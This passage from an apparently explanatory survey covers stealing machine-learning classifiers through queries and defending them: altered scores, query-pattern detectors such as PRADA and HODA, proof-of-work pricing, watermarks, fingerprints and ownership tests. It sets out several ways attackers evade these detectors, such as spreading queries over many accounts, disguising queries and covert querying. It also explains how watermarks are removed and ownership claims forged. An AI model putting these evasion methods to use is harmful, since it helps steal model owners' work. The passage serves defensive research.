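The copies lost 17.4, 29.6 and 13.3 points of accuracy, while the service lost none. To reduce the copies' accuracy by the same amount without the limit, the service would have had to lose 27.5, 32.9 and 22.2 points of its own. Fidelity also fell, from 49% to 31% on CIFAR-100 and from 83% to 52% on CIFAR-10.

These losses apply only to an attacker who trains on the altered scores. An attacker who trains on labels alone gets the same copy as before, and in these experiments that copy was as good as one trained on unaltered scores. Against this attacker, ADS-C gives no more protection than a label-only service. An attacker can easily tell whether to switch to labels by training one copy on the scores and another on the labels from the same set of answers, then checking which agrees better with the service on held-out queries.

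Ullah and Khojasteh also tested a version that does not apply the limit to a random 10% of inputs and so returns some false labels. On CIFAR-100, the label-only copy fell to 38.5%, but the service lost 6.4 points, a ratio of 1.35. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.07, barely above break-even.

The attack in these tests was also fairly weak. The attacker had all the training images but trained a small network from scratch, without the usual altered versions of each image. The pretrained copies described earlier were far more accurate on CIFAR-10, even when the attacker received only labels. Ullah and Khojasteh also did not test an attacker who tries to reconstruct the original scores. They argue that the hidden proxy makes this difficult, and that repeating a query is useless because the same input always gets the same answer. An attacker could still send slightly different versions of an input,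 as in the ModelGuard tests.

### Customers who need honest probabilities

Altering the probabilities without changing the winning class preserves accuracy, but some customers use the probabilities themselves. In the email example, ADS-C lowered the probability of spam from 0.67 to 0.39. A customer who deletes only emails with a spam probability above 0.6 would keep this one, although its label has not changed. A lender that multiplies an altered probability of default by the size of a loan would calculate the wrong expected loss.

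Ullah and Khojasteh measure this cost as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true to the altered probabilities, weighted by the true ones. It was 0.8 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100 at the setting they recommend, so the altered scores typically understate the probabilities of the likely classes by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5.

Some uses of the scores tolerate moderate changes. Tang and colleagues tested whether a customer could still use the highest score to recognise photographs of an unfamiliar kind. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen familiar photograph gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With ModelGuard-S, this chance was at least 0.8 when the total change was at most 0.75, and in most cases above 0.7 up to a total change of 1.5. With labels alone, it was 0.5 because every answer looks equally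 certain.

### Choosing what to return

If customers use only the winning class, the owner should return only that class. Altered scores would not protect the classifier any better against an informed attacker. ADS-C is useful mainly for a service that cannot change the format of its answers. There, it would still mislead attackers who do not check their training data.

If customers need to know which cases are doubtful, ModelGuard-S is the best supported of the altered-score methods. It adds almost no delay, whereas prediction poisoning and ModelGuard-W slow down every answer noticeably. A service could also mark doubtful cases with a simple flag, but for a linear model this can reveal the scale of the weights, which an attacker couldn't learn from labels alone. If the flag appears whenever the confidence falls below a published threshold of 80%, the attacker can find inputs where the probability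 is exactly 0.8 and use them to calculate the scale.

If customers use the probabilities in calculations, the owner has to return accurate ones. Removing decimals that nobody uses stops the simplest forms of weight recovery but does little to protect a linear model. The owner then has to protect the model by controlling who can send queries and how many.

An owner who wants to alter the scores should first attack the altered service in three ways, using the same queries each time: training a copy on the scores as received, on the labels alone, and on reconstructed scores. The break-even test should then use the most accurate copy. For prediction poisoning on Caltech256, the copy's loss of accuracy would then be 0.2 points instead of 16.8.

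## Detecting extraction and making it costly

The owner of a service that returns accurate probabilities can still monitor how customers use it and add a cost to each query. Oliynyk and colleagues point out in their survey that a detector only alerts the owner to an attempt to copy the model. The owner then has to block the account, give it worse answers or raise its costs.

### Distances between successive queries

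Many attackers start with a few genuine inputs and alter them to make the rest, which leaves unusually regular distances between queries. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector for this in *PRADA*. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and they expect the distances between an honest customer's queries to do the same. An attacker who changes each of the 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.1 gets a new image at a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original. Hundreds of such images produce a spike at 2.8 instead of a bell curve.

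For each new query, PRADA looks for the customer's nearest earlier query in the same predicted class and records the distance. To save memory, it leaves out earlier queries that were very close to others. Once it has more than 100 distances for a customer, it discards those more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic of the rest:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i} a_i\, x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

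Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar{x}$ is the mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from the normal distribution. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$, which the owner sets.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on classifiers for MNIST digits and German traffic signs. Thirty simulated customers sent 6,000 queries each, using test images, images from similar collections or random pixels. The table shows how many queries each attacker made before PRADA raised an alarm.

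| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Signs, δ = 0.87 | Signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, then inputs near the decision boundary | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Genuine images, then small alterations | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Genuine images, then large alterations | 130 | missed | 440 |
| Genuine images, then color changes | not tested | 550 | 440 |
| *False alarms per block of 50 honest queries* | *0%* | *0%* | *0.1%* |

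Despite these apparently short delays, the attackers who altered images had already sent 100 genuine digits or 430 genuine signs without raising an alarm. In the attack with large alterations, a copy trained on only the genuine digits agreed with the target model on 82.9% of test images, compared with 97.9% after 102,400 queries. For traffic signs, agreement rose from 32.0% with only the genuine images to 47.6% at the end of the attack.

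The false-alarm rate of 0.1% leaves out one group of honest customers, simulated cars that each sent 30 pictures of the same sign while approaching it. These pictures are close together, like an attacker's, and triggered many alarms at a threshold of 0.94. The 0.1% rate applies to each block of queries, and a customer who sends 6,000 queries fills 120 blocks. If the alarms were independent, about 11% of such customers would trigger at least one ($1 - 0.999^{120}$).

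An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes 3 to 10 dummies per useful query. In one attack on the digit classifier, 1,600 useful queries needed 14,274 dummies. The real effort may be greater, because the researchers calculated only how far apart the dummies should be, and four simple ways of producing such images failed.

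Attackers who send only natural photographs don't need dummy queries to evade PRADA. *D-ADD* (2025) plotted the distances between queries in a Knockoff Nets attack, which sends photographs from an unrelated collection, and found that PRADA could not distinguish them from the distances between an honest customer's queries.

### Easy and hard inputs

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that can catch such photographs. The owner saves versions of the classifier at several points during training and runs every query through all of them. An input's hardness is the number of versions before its label settles, so an input is easy if the early versions give it its final label. With five versions, a picture labelled "cat, dog, dog, dog, dog" has a hardness of 1. A picture with the same label throughout has a hardness of 0, and one whose label changes at the last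 version has a hardness of 4.

Most genuine CIFAR-10 images are easy for the classifier because they resemble its training data, while altered images and unrelated photographs are mostly harder. HODA therefore compares the share of a customer's images at each level of difficulty with the normal shares. It uses the Pearson distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of shares. The table gives an invented example.

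| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mix | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | |
| Customer A | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.03 |
| Customer B | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 1.79 |

The owner sets the threshold by drawing 40,000 random sets of genuine inputs and taking the largest distance among them, which requires no examples of attacks. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with five saved versions, the threshold after 100 queries was 0.044, so only customer B would trigger an alarm.

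Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 honest customers, and 10,000 attackers for each of four attacks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. Using 11 saved versions of the classifier, HODA caught every attacker after 100 queries and wrongly flagged 0.02% of honest customers. On CIFAR-10, PRADA needed 500 queries to catch about 95% of the attackers who altered images, and it still caught fewer than 5% of those who sent unrelated photographs. Early detection matters because copies trained on 100 unrelated photographs were only about 17% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with about 79% for those trained on 50,000.

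The false-alarm rate was so low partly because the honest customers' images came from the same test set as the images used to set the threshold. When simulated customers sent photographs of the same classes from another collection, STL10, HODA wrongly flagged 5.27% of these customers. A threshold of 0.25 would have brought that rate close to zero with almost no loss of detection, but an owner would have to know about such customers in advance to choose it.

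An attacker who has some genuine images can hide the attack queries among them. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 genuine images and made nine out of ten queries genuine, so the attack took ten times as many queries. On CIFAR-10, HODA then could not reliably detect attackers who used unrelated photographs, even after 4,000 queries. In the other cases, detection improved as the attacker sent more queries.

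HODA targets attackers who have little genuine data. The MixMatch attacker used 250 queries to come close to the accuracy of a house-number classifier, and all of them were genuine images. Such queries have the same mix of easy and hard inputs as an honest customer's.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose that 10 of a service's 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, and that a detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It would flag 9 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

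| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 9 |
| Honest customers | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **about 1,009** |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If the owner blocked every flagged account, about 111 honest customers would lose access for each attacker stopped. Catching all ten attackers would add only one real alarm, but lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 900 false ones. There would be about 20 false alarms and 10 real ones at HODA's rate of 0.02%, and about 5,270 false ones at the 5.27% measured with the STL10 photographs.

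A second test of the flagged accounts can help. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it leaves about 8 attackers and 10 honest customers, few enough to investigate by hand. In practice the mistakes are often related, because most detectors tend to flag customers with unusual data.

Repeating a test also raises the chance of at least one false alarm. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) ran a weekly test with a 1% threshold on traffic that contained no attack, and a quarter of the runs raised an alarm within 16 weeks. A test that accumulates evidence from week to week keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, but it reacts more slowly than the simpler weekly test.

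Because most alarms are false, the owner should respond in a way that an honest customer can tolerate. For instance, the owner could round a flagged account's scores or ask the customer to explain the unusual use. Juuti and colleagues suggest returning the second or third most likely class after an alarm. This would damage the attacker's copy, but it would also give wrong answers to every honest customer flagged by mistake.

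### Campaigns spread over many accounts

PRADA and HODA check each account separately, so an attacker can avoid both by opening more accounts. The campaigns in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* used 50 accounts to send about 1,640 queries a week to a language model, or about 33 per account. At that rate, an account would take three weeks to reach the 100 queries that HODA needs. In a service with 100,000 accounts, such a campaign would involve 0.05% of them.

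In one disguised campaign, each attacking account imitated one week of a real customer's use and replaced only the relevant questions with reworded ones. The campaign evaded every detector that examined the queries themselves. A detector that tracked how many accounts sent mostly questions on the attacker's subject caught it 58% of the time. The disguise also limited the attacker's gains. With 1,891 queries, the attacker's model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 3.5 percentage points from 34.4%.

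Some detectors avoid the problem by ignoring accounts. *FlowGuard* (2026), a detector for classifiers that monitor energy networks for intrusions, learns what genuine inputs look like and judges each query on its own, so splitting the queries among 100 or 1,000 accounts makes no difference. This approach is suited to detecting data-free attacks, in which a generator makes the inputs, but an attacker who has recorded genuine network traffic could send that instead.

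Other detectors compare a whole window of traffic with normal traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tested this approach against an attacker who was copying a sentiment classifier for film reviews and adapted the queries to look normal. When the attack made up 5% of the traffic, adapting the queries lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70%. At 10% or more, the detector caught every version of the attack. Adapting the queries also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4% and its fidelity from 78.3% to 70.1%. An attacker can also hide by sending queries slowly. If a service answers a million queries a week, a campaign of 1,640 queries in one week is 0.16% of the traffic, far below the shares in this test.

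Owners can also look for signs that several accounts belong together, such as shared payment details or similar timing. The simulation in *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) assumes that an attacker's program sends requests at much more regular intervals than a heavy honest user but has about as many sessions per day. These patterns are assumed rather than measured, and a program can easily add random delays. The simulated attackers shifted work from blocked accounts to their remaining ones, so blocking one account at a time only slowed them down.

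*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) is about the software that distributes queries among accounts. Such software also has ordinary uses. The paper cites programmers' requests for coding tools that switch between several access keys to avoid usage limits, so switching keys does not prove extraction.

Results for different detectors are hard to compare. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), researchers still have no shared way to specify how strong an attacker they assume.

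### What an efficient monitor cannot see

Better statistics may not close these gaps. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) designed ways to query a function without revealing what the attacker is learning. An observer with realistic computing power who sees every query and answer learns nothing beyond what the answers to random inputs would reveal.

The simplest example uses a parity function, which adds up certain bits of the input and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Suppose the secret function adds the first and third of four bits, and the attacker wants its answer for 1000. The attacker first queries some random inputs, including 0110 and 0011, and gets 1 for both. Adding these to 1000 bit by bit, without carrying, gives 1101. The attacker sends this, and the service returns 1. The answer for 1101 is the sum of the answers for the three inputs, again without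 carrying, so the attacker can cancel the two known answers and get 1, the answer for 1000. The owner never sees 1000, only queries that look random.

With longer inputs, the attacker also flips a few bits at random before sending the query. Otherwise, the owner could test a guess about the hidden query by solving linear equations. The flips turn this into a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN), which cryptographers generally assume no efficient algorithm can solve. They also make some of the decoded answers wrong, which the attacker has to tolerate.

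Canetti and Karchmer extended the technique to decision trees. The attacker cannot decode single answers from a tree, but many answers together reveal which small groups of features influence the result, which is enough to build an approximate copy. The proof for parities assumes that a low-noise version of LPN is hard, while the one for decision trees assumes that solving the standard version takes nearly exponential time.

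*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) applies this to detectors. The paper calls a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy the model. If LPN is as hard as the earlier proof for decision trees assumes, no efficient defence that only analyses queries can be both complete and sound for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent. The attack used to prove this works without any knowledge of the defence.

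The theorem is less discouraging for many real services, because Canetti and Karchmer's masked queries look like uniformly random bit strings and escape detection only if honest customers send such inputs too. A photograph classifier can reject random pixels without affecting honest customers. Karchmer extended the technique to inputs whose features are independent but not uniform, though only for functions that depend on very few features. The features of real photographs and customer records are strongly related, so the extension does not cover them. The theorem also applies only to defences that analyse queries, so pricing or identity checks could still work.

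Karchmer also shows how a defence could be provably secure. If a defence forces attackers to send queries that look like an honest customer's, and if learning the model from honest queries is hard, copying the model is hard. The second condition is hard to meet for most classifiers, because their owners trained them on ordinary examples.

*Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) distributes queries among $k$ servers so that any $k-1$ of them, even working together, learn no more than they would from random examples. If an attacker used accounts in place of servers, the owner could miss the attack by failing to link just one account to the others.

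### Prices, limits and identity checks

Prices and limits apply to every customer, so the provider can use them without recognising an attack. Their effect depends mainly on how many queries the attacker needs. The table compares an attack that uses 4,000 queries, the larger budget in the MixMatch experiments, with one that uses a million. A million is about the number needed to recover the weights of a network with 80,000 parameters and one hidden layer from its scores.

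| Measure | 4,000 queries | 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0001 per query, Amazon's old price | $0.40 | $100 |
| $0.01 per query | $40 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 queries a day, one account | 4 days | 2.7 years |
| 100 queries a day, one account | 40 days | 27 years |
| 100 queries a day, 100 accounts | 1 day | 100 days |

Ordinary prices don't stop the smaller attack. At one cent per query, the attacker pays $40 once, while a customer who sends 1,000 queries a day pays $3,650 a year. A strict daily query limit delays the attack by weeks, but only if the attacker has a single account. Both measures hinder the larger attack much more.

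Limits therefore work only if accounts are hard to obtain. An owner can require each account to have a verified company or a payment card that no other account uses. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues calculate that if HODA stopped every account after 100 queries, an attacker who needed 50,000 queries would need 500 accounts. At the same rate, if each verified account cost $10, an attack of 4,000 queries would need 40 accounts and cost an extra $400, while an attack of a million queries would need 10,000 accounts and cost an extra $100,000. But an attacker whose queries look genuine would not trigger HODA and could send all 4,000 from one account.

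### Puzzles that depend on the query

A fixed price per query is the same for all queries, although some reveal more about the model than others. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that requires more computation from customers whose queries reveal more. Before releasing an answer, the service sends a puzzle. The customer's computer has to find a string of characters that, when added to a given text and put through a scrambling function, produces a result beginning with $k$ zero bits. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, about 1,000 for 10 zeros and a million for 20, but the service can check the solution in one step.

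To estimate how much a query reveals, the owner divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and compares the classes these models predict for the query. The query gets a low score if the predictions agree and a high score if they differ. The service adds up each customer's scores and subtracts the total expected from an honest customer with the same number of queries. If the difference is $x$, the time needed to solve the puzzle grows as $1.0075^x$. This factor is about 2 when $x$ is 100 and about 1,760 when $x$ is 1,000.

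The table shows the total time that queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier took, with and without the puzzles.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | |
| MixMatch attacker with genuine images | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Knockoff Nets attacker with unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
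| Data-free attacker | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles made the Knockoff Nets attack take 174 times as long but added only 31 seconds to the MixMatch attack, which produced the best copy. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that genuine inputs are valuable to an attacker but note that such inputs may be hard to collect. Even a large slowdown may cost the attacker little money. If a rented processor core costs 5 cents an hour, 24 hours cost $1.20 and 34 days about $41.

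Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and chose low-cost queries. An attacker with genuine images gained nothing, because such images hardly differ in cost. Another attacker, who chose the inputs with the most certain answers, reduced the cost but usually got a worse copy.

Dziedzic and colleagues did not test an attacker with several accounts. They argue that such an attacker still has to solve a puzzle for each account, but the puzzles become hard only as a single account's excess grows. An account with an excess of 1,000 gets puzzles about 830 times as long as one with an excess of 100, so an attacker who splits an excess of 1,000 evenly across ten accounts avoids almost all of the extra work. Setting the difficulty separately for each query would remove this advantage, but Dziedzic and colleagues leave that for future work.

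Query limits work better when the service also returns less information. Recovering the weights of the fraud detector described earlier takes an estimated 8,000 queries if the service returns precise scores, and about 3 million if it returns only labels. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the first attack would take 8 days and the second about 8 years. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish the second in about a month. Combining the two defenses does little to protect a logistic regression, which takes few queries to copy even from labels.

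## Proving that a model was copied

A patient attacker may get past every measure described so far, and the owner may later find a competing service that looks like a copy. Agreement on most inputs is weak evidence of copying, because two classifiers that are each right on 95% of inputs agree on at least 90% of them, even if different companies trained them on different data. The owner needs inputs on which a copy would behave like the original and an unrelated model would not. These can be inputs for which the owner trained the target model in advance to give unusual answers (a watermark), inputs close to the target model's decision boundary (a fingerprint), or the target model's training data.

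### A test with 20 secret labels

Suppose the owner of a ten-class classifier has 20 secret inputs with unusual labels, and the suspect model returns 10 of those labels. If an unrelated model matches each label with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the probability of 10 or more matches is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.000007$$

or about 1 in 140,000. The owner could rule out chance even though the suspect model missed half the labels.

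Both assumptions can fail. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran unrelated CIFAR-10 classifiers on the secret inputs of five methods. The highest match rate ranged from 1% to 28%, depending on the method. At 28%, an unrelated model would match 10 or more of 20 labels about 3% of the time.

The matches may also depend on each other. Many watermarks give every secret input the same mark and the same label, so an unrelated model that happens to associate that mark with that label may match on nearly all of them. In the extreme case, an unrelated model has a 10% chance of matching all 20 labels and otherwise matches none. The average match rate is still 0.1, but the probability of 10 or more matches is now 10%.

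A safer test compares the suspect model's number of matches with those of several unrelated models. The strength of the evidence depends on how many unrelated models the owner trains. If none of 20 reaches 10 matches, the true share of unrelated models that would do so could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Liu and colleagues also describe how a judge could handle a claim. Before any dispute, the owner publishes a timestamped commitment, a short code that fixes the model, the secret inputs and their labels without revealing them. The judge later checks that the code matches the evidence and is older than any commitment from the other side. The owner's model must then return the secret labels, and the suspect model must return at least a threshold number of them. Basing that threshold on unrelated models catches more copies than basing it on known copies, but makes false accusations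 more likely.

### Why ordinary watermarks vanish

To watermark a classifier, the owner adds secret inputs with deliberately wrong labels to the training set. For example, the owner might put a small white square on some images of the digit 1 and label them "9". Large networks learn such exceptions with little loss of accuracy, but a copy trained on the classifier's answers often doesn't learn them.

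Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show why with a small example. Genuine inputs have two features between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 1 if their sum exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. As a watermark, the owner also wants the answer 1 whenever $x_2 = -1$, a value that no genuine input has. The following network does both, answering 1 when its score $s$ is positive:

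$$s = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 + 2) + 1$$

For genuine inputs, this equals $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, as it should. At $x_2 = -1$, it equals $x_1$, so it is positive whenever $x_1$ is.

An attacker who queries only genuine inputs gets a copy whose score is $0.96x_1 + 1.08\,\text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$. The copy is accurate on genuine inputs, but at $x_2 = -1$ its score is at most −0.04, so it answers 0. The copy lacks the watermark, even though the attacker did not try to remove it, because no query fell in the region that contained it. Jia and colleagues found a similar separation in a digit classifier, where marked images activated different neurons from ordinary ones.

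### Tying the watermark to normal behaviour

Entangled watermarks make the network use the same neurons for marked and ordinary inputs. The owner chooses a source class and a target class, adds a mark to inputs from the source class, and labels them as the target class. During training, the owner also rewards the network for representing the marked inputs and genuine members of the target class similarly in its hidden layers:

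$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \kappa \sum_{l} \text{SNNL}_l$$

The soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL) of layer $l$ is high when the two groups overlap, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. The loss for each input is minus the logarithm of the share of nearby inputs that belong to the same group, with closer neighbours counting more. If an input has one neighbour from each group at equal distances, the share is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the neighbour from the other group is much further away, the loss is close to zero.

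Jia and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who had the target's training inputs and trained a copy on the target's answers. The table shows how often the copies gave the secret label, minus the rate for unmarked models.

| Classifier | Ordinary watermark | Entangled watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Spoken words | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% |
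| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% |

Entangling the watermark lowered the target models' accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average. Jia and colleagues establish a match with a t-test that compares the suspect's rate with the 10% expected by chance. The test needs 30 queries for 95% confidence if the suspect's rate is above 23%, and just under 100 if it is 18.74%.

In the more recent *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a simulated copy on the target model's answers and measure how badly the copy does on the secret labels. They then adjust the target model so that the copy learns more of those labels from its answers, and repeat the process. The table shows how often real copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the secret label after 50,000 queries.

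| Watermark | Copy trained on scores | Copy trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Entangled | 15.0% | 0.6% |
| T2S | 99.9% | 97.6% |

Unmarked models gave the T2S labels only 0.3% of the time, and the watermark lowered the target's accuracy by about half a point. On CIFAR-100, the watermark's rate in label-only copies was lower, at 68.7%. The results for entangled watermarks also show that two protections conflict. Withholding scores makes a model harder to copy, but it also makes a copy less likely to inherit the watermark.

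An attacker who has some correct labels may weaken even T2S. When Mei and colleagues trained a smaller network on both the target's scores and the true labels, the secret-label rate fell to 73.9% on CIFAR-10, still far above the rate for unmarked models.

### Removing a watermark from the copy

Once the attacker has a copy, further training may remove the watermark. Jia and colleagues first tried pruning, which deletes the neurons that ordinary inputs activate least. Entangled watermarks resisted it well. Pruning brought the secret-label rate below 20% only when it also lowered the copy's accuracy by more than 40 points.

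*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a much more effective attack. A watermark usually consists of ordinary inputs with a mark added and a new label, so a decision boundary must run between the marked and unmarked versions. The attacker makes large adversarial changes to some ordinary inputs, assigns them random labels, and trains the model on them along with correctly labelled inputs. This moves the boundaries around ordinary inputs, including the one the watermark depends on. The attacker also pushes the last layer's weights away from their original values.

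Xiao and colleagues tested this attack directly on a watermarked CIFAR-10 classifier, using 5% of the data. The secret-label rate of an entangled watermark fell from 99.9% to 8.8%, while accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. Unmarked models gave the secret label 17.5% of the time, so the treated model showed less sign of the watermark than models that never had one.

Their own watermark uses a varied collection of unrelated images instead of marked versions of ordinary inputs. The owner trains the classifier to give all these images one secret label, then tests whether the suspect model still groups them together. The test measures the share of images that receive either the secret label or a second label that tends to replace it after removal attempts. In copies of the CIFAR-10 classifier made with the stronger of two extraction attacks, this share was 94.0% before the removal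 attack and 79.3% after it, compared with 12.0% for unmarked models. Across five tasks and both extraction attacks, it ranged from 64.7% to 88.7% after removal.

Published survival rates for watermarks depend heavily on the experiment. In CIFAR-10 copies trained on scores, Mei and colleagues measured a 15% survival rate for entangled watermarks, while Xiao and colleagues measured more than 99% with different extraction attacks. An owner should therefore test a watermark by copying their own model in several ways before relying on it. New designs keep appearing, such as the one for distilled models in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026).

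A thief can leave the watermark in place and try to block the test for it. Jia and colleagues tried two filters for unusual inputs on a copied clothing classifier. The filters caught 93% and 99.9% of the marked images, but they also rejected genuine images, which reduced accuracy by 8.6 and 7.0 percentage points.

Some watermarks require no change to the model. DAWN, one of the methods Liu and colleagues examined, uses a secret key to select a small share of queries and returns false answers to them. A copy trained on DAWN's answers learns the false ones too, and the owner can test for them. But honest customers also get false answers, and a copy trained on few queries may have learned too few of them for a convincing test.

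### Fingerprints near the decision boundary

An owner can fingerprint a model that is already in use, because fingerprinting requires no retraining and does not affect accuracy. IPGuard changes an ordinary input step by step until it lies close to the decision boundary of the owner's model. Independently trained models usually have slightly different boundaries, so they are more likely to label such inputs differently. The owner records the labels their own model gives these inputs and counts how many the suspect model reproduces.

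A trained copy's decision boundaries also differ slightly from the target's. The copies of the clothing classifier described earlier agreed with their target much less often on adversarial examples than on ordinary images. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that some fingerprinting methods, including IPGuard, had not been rigorously tested against model extraction.

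A method by Lukas and colleagues deals with this by having the owner first train unrelated models and copies of the target. The owner then searches for altered inputs to which the target and its copies give a chosen wrong label but the unrelated models do not. When Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, one unrelated model matched 28% of the labels, while every known copy matched at least 87%. These copies started from the target's own weights, so they were closer to it than an attacker's copy would normally be. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the owner has to train many models.

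### Testing for traces of the training data

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) uses the owner's private training data to test whether a model was copied. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundaries away from its training examples. A copy learns from the target's answers, so it may inherit some of this pattern even if the attacker never saw the data.

To measure the distance to a boundary, the owner adds noise to an input in a random direction, step by step, until the suspect's label changes. This requires access only to the suspect's labels. The owner repeats the measurement 30 times for each input, using three types of noise, and does the same for inputs that were not in the training set.

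As a simplified example, suppose that ten training images keep their labels for 12 steps on average and ten fresh images for 9, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The t statistic is

$$t = \frac{12 - 9}{\sqrt{2^2/10 + 2^2/10}} = 3.35$$

If the suspect model treated both groups alike, a difference this large in the expected direction would occur about 0.2% of the time (the p-value). In the full method, a small regression model first combines the 30 distances for each image into one score. The owner trains it on the target model, using images whose status is known.

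The table shows the p-values that Maini and colleagues obtained with ten private images and label access to the suspect model.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | $10^{-42}$ | $10^{-44}$ |
| The target after further training | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| Copy trained on scores | $10^{-4}$ | 0.1 |
| Copy trained on labels | $10^{-4}$ | 0.1 |
| Independent model | 0.68 | 1 |

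The evidence was strongest when the thief had the model's weights and weakest when the thief copied the model through queries. On CIFAR-100, ten images were not enough to identify either kind of extracted copy, and identifying the one trained on the model's scores took about 40. Testing 100 images takes up to 30,000 queries, which would cost up to $3 at Amazon's old price.

The test can also wrongly flag a competitor's independently trained model as stolen. Szyller and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves and trained one model on each. The test flagged the second model as stolen from the first, with a p-value of about $10^{-8}$, even though the two shared no training images. Using more private images increased the confidence of this false result. The original experiments did not reveal the problem because their independent model was trained on the same public images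 that the owner used to set up the test.

Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on similar data have decision boundaries at similar distances from any given input. A small p-value therefore shows only that the suspect model treats the two groups of images differently, which can happen without theft. The test could wrongly flag one of two banks that buy records from the same supplier, or a company that lawfully trained its own model on the same data.

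Thieves can avoid detection by training on adversarial examples, which changes the distances that the test measures. Szyller and colleagues showed this with a thief who had the owner's training data, which they considered the hardest case for avoiding detection. The p-values rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the test missed both models. The adversarial training lowered the models' accuracy by 6 and 13 points, respectively.

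### Forged claims

The accuser may also be dishonest. Some adversarial examples fool many models trained for the same task, including models that the examples' creator has never seen. Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can register such inputs as secret evidence, wait for a competitor to release a model, and then claim that it is a copy. A timestamp does not prevent this, because the accuser prepares the evidence before the competitor's model exists.

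The researchers tested their forged evidence on Amazon's Rekognition service, which recognises features of faces, without knowing its design or training data. Rekognition's answers matched about 68% of the forged labels, above the strictest threshold they considered for watermarks and fingerprints, which was 59%. On CIFAR-10, preparing the false evidence took about 14 minutes, plus about three hours to train ten helper models.

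A judge can defend against false claims by training unrelated models and rejecting any evidence that also matches them. But an accuser who can submit many claims could learn how the judge's models behave and design evidence that doesn't match them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them. For some watermarks and fingerprints, the judge can instead generate the secret inputs. *FIT-Print* (2025) confirms that existing fingerprints are open to false claims and proposes a more restrictive type, the targeted fingerprint, as a remedy.

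The thief can also forge evidence by adding a second watermark to the copy and claiming to be its owner. Timestamps help because the real owner can register the original before the copy exists. Jia and colleagues found that light pruning and retraining on the target's answers removed the thief's watermark but left the owner's in place.

### Matching a service to a private version

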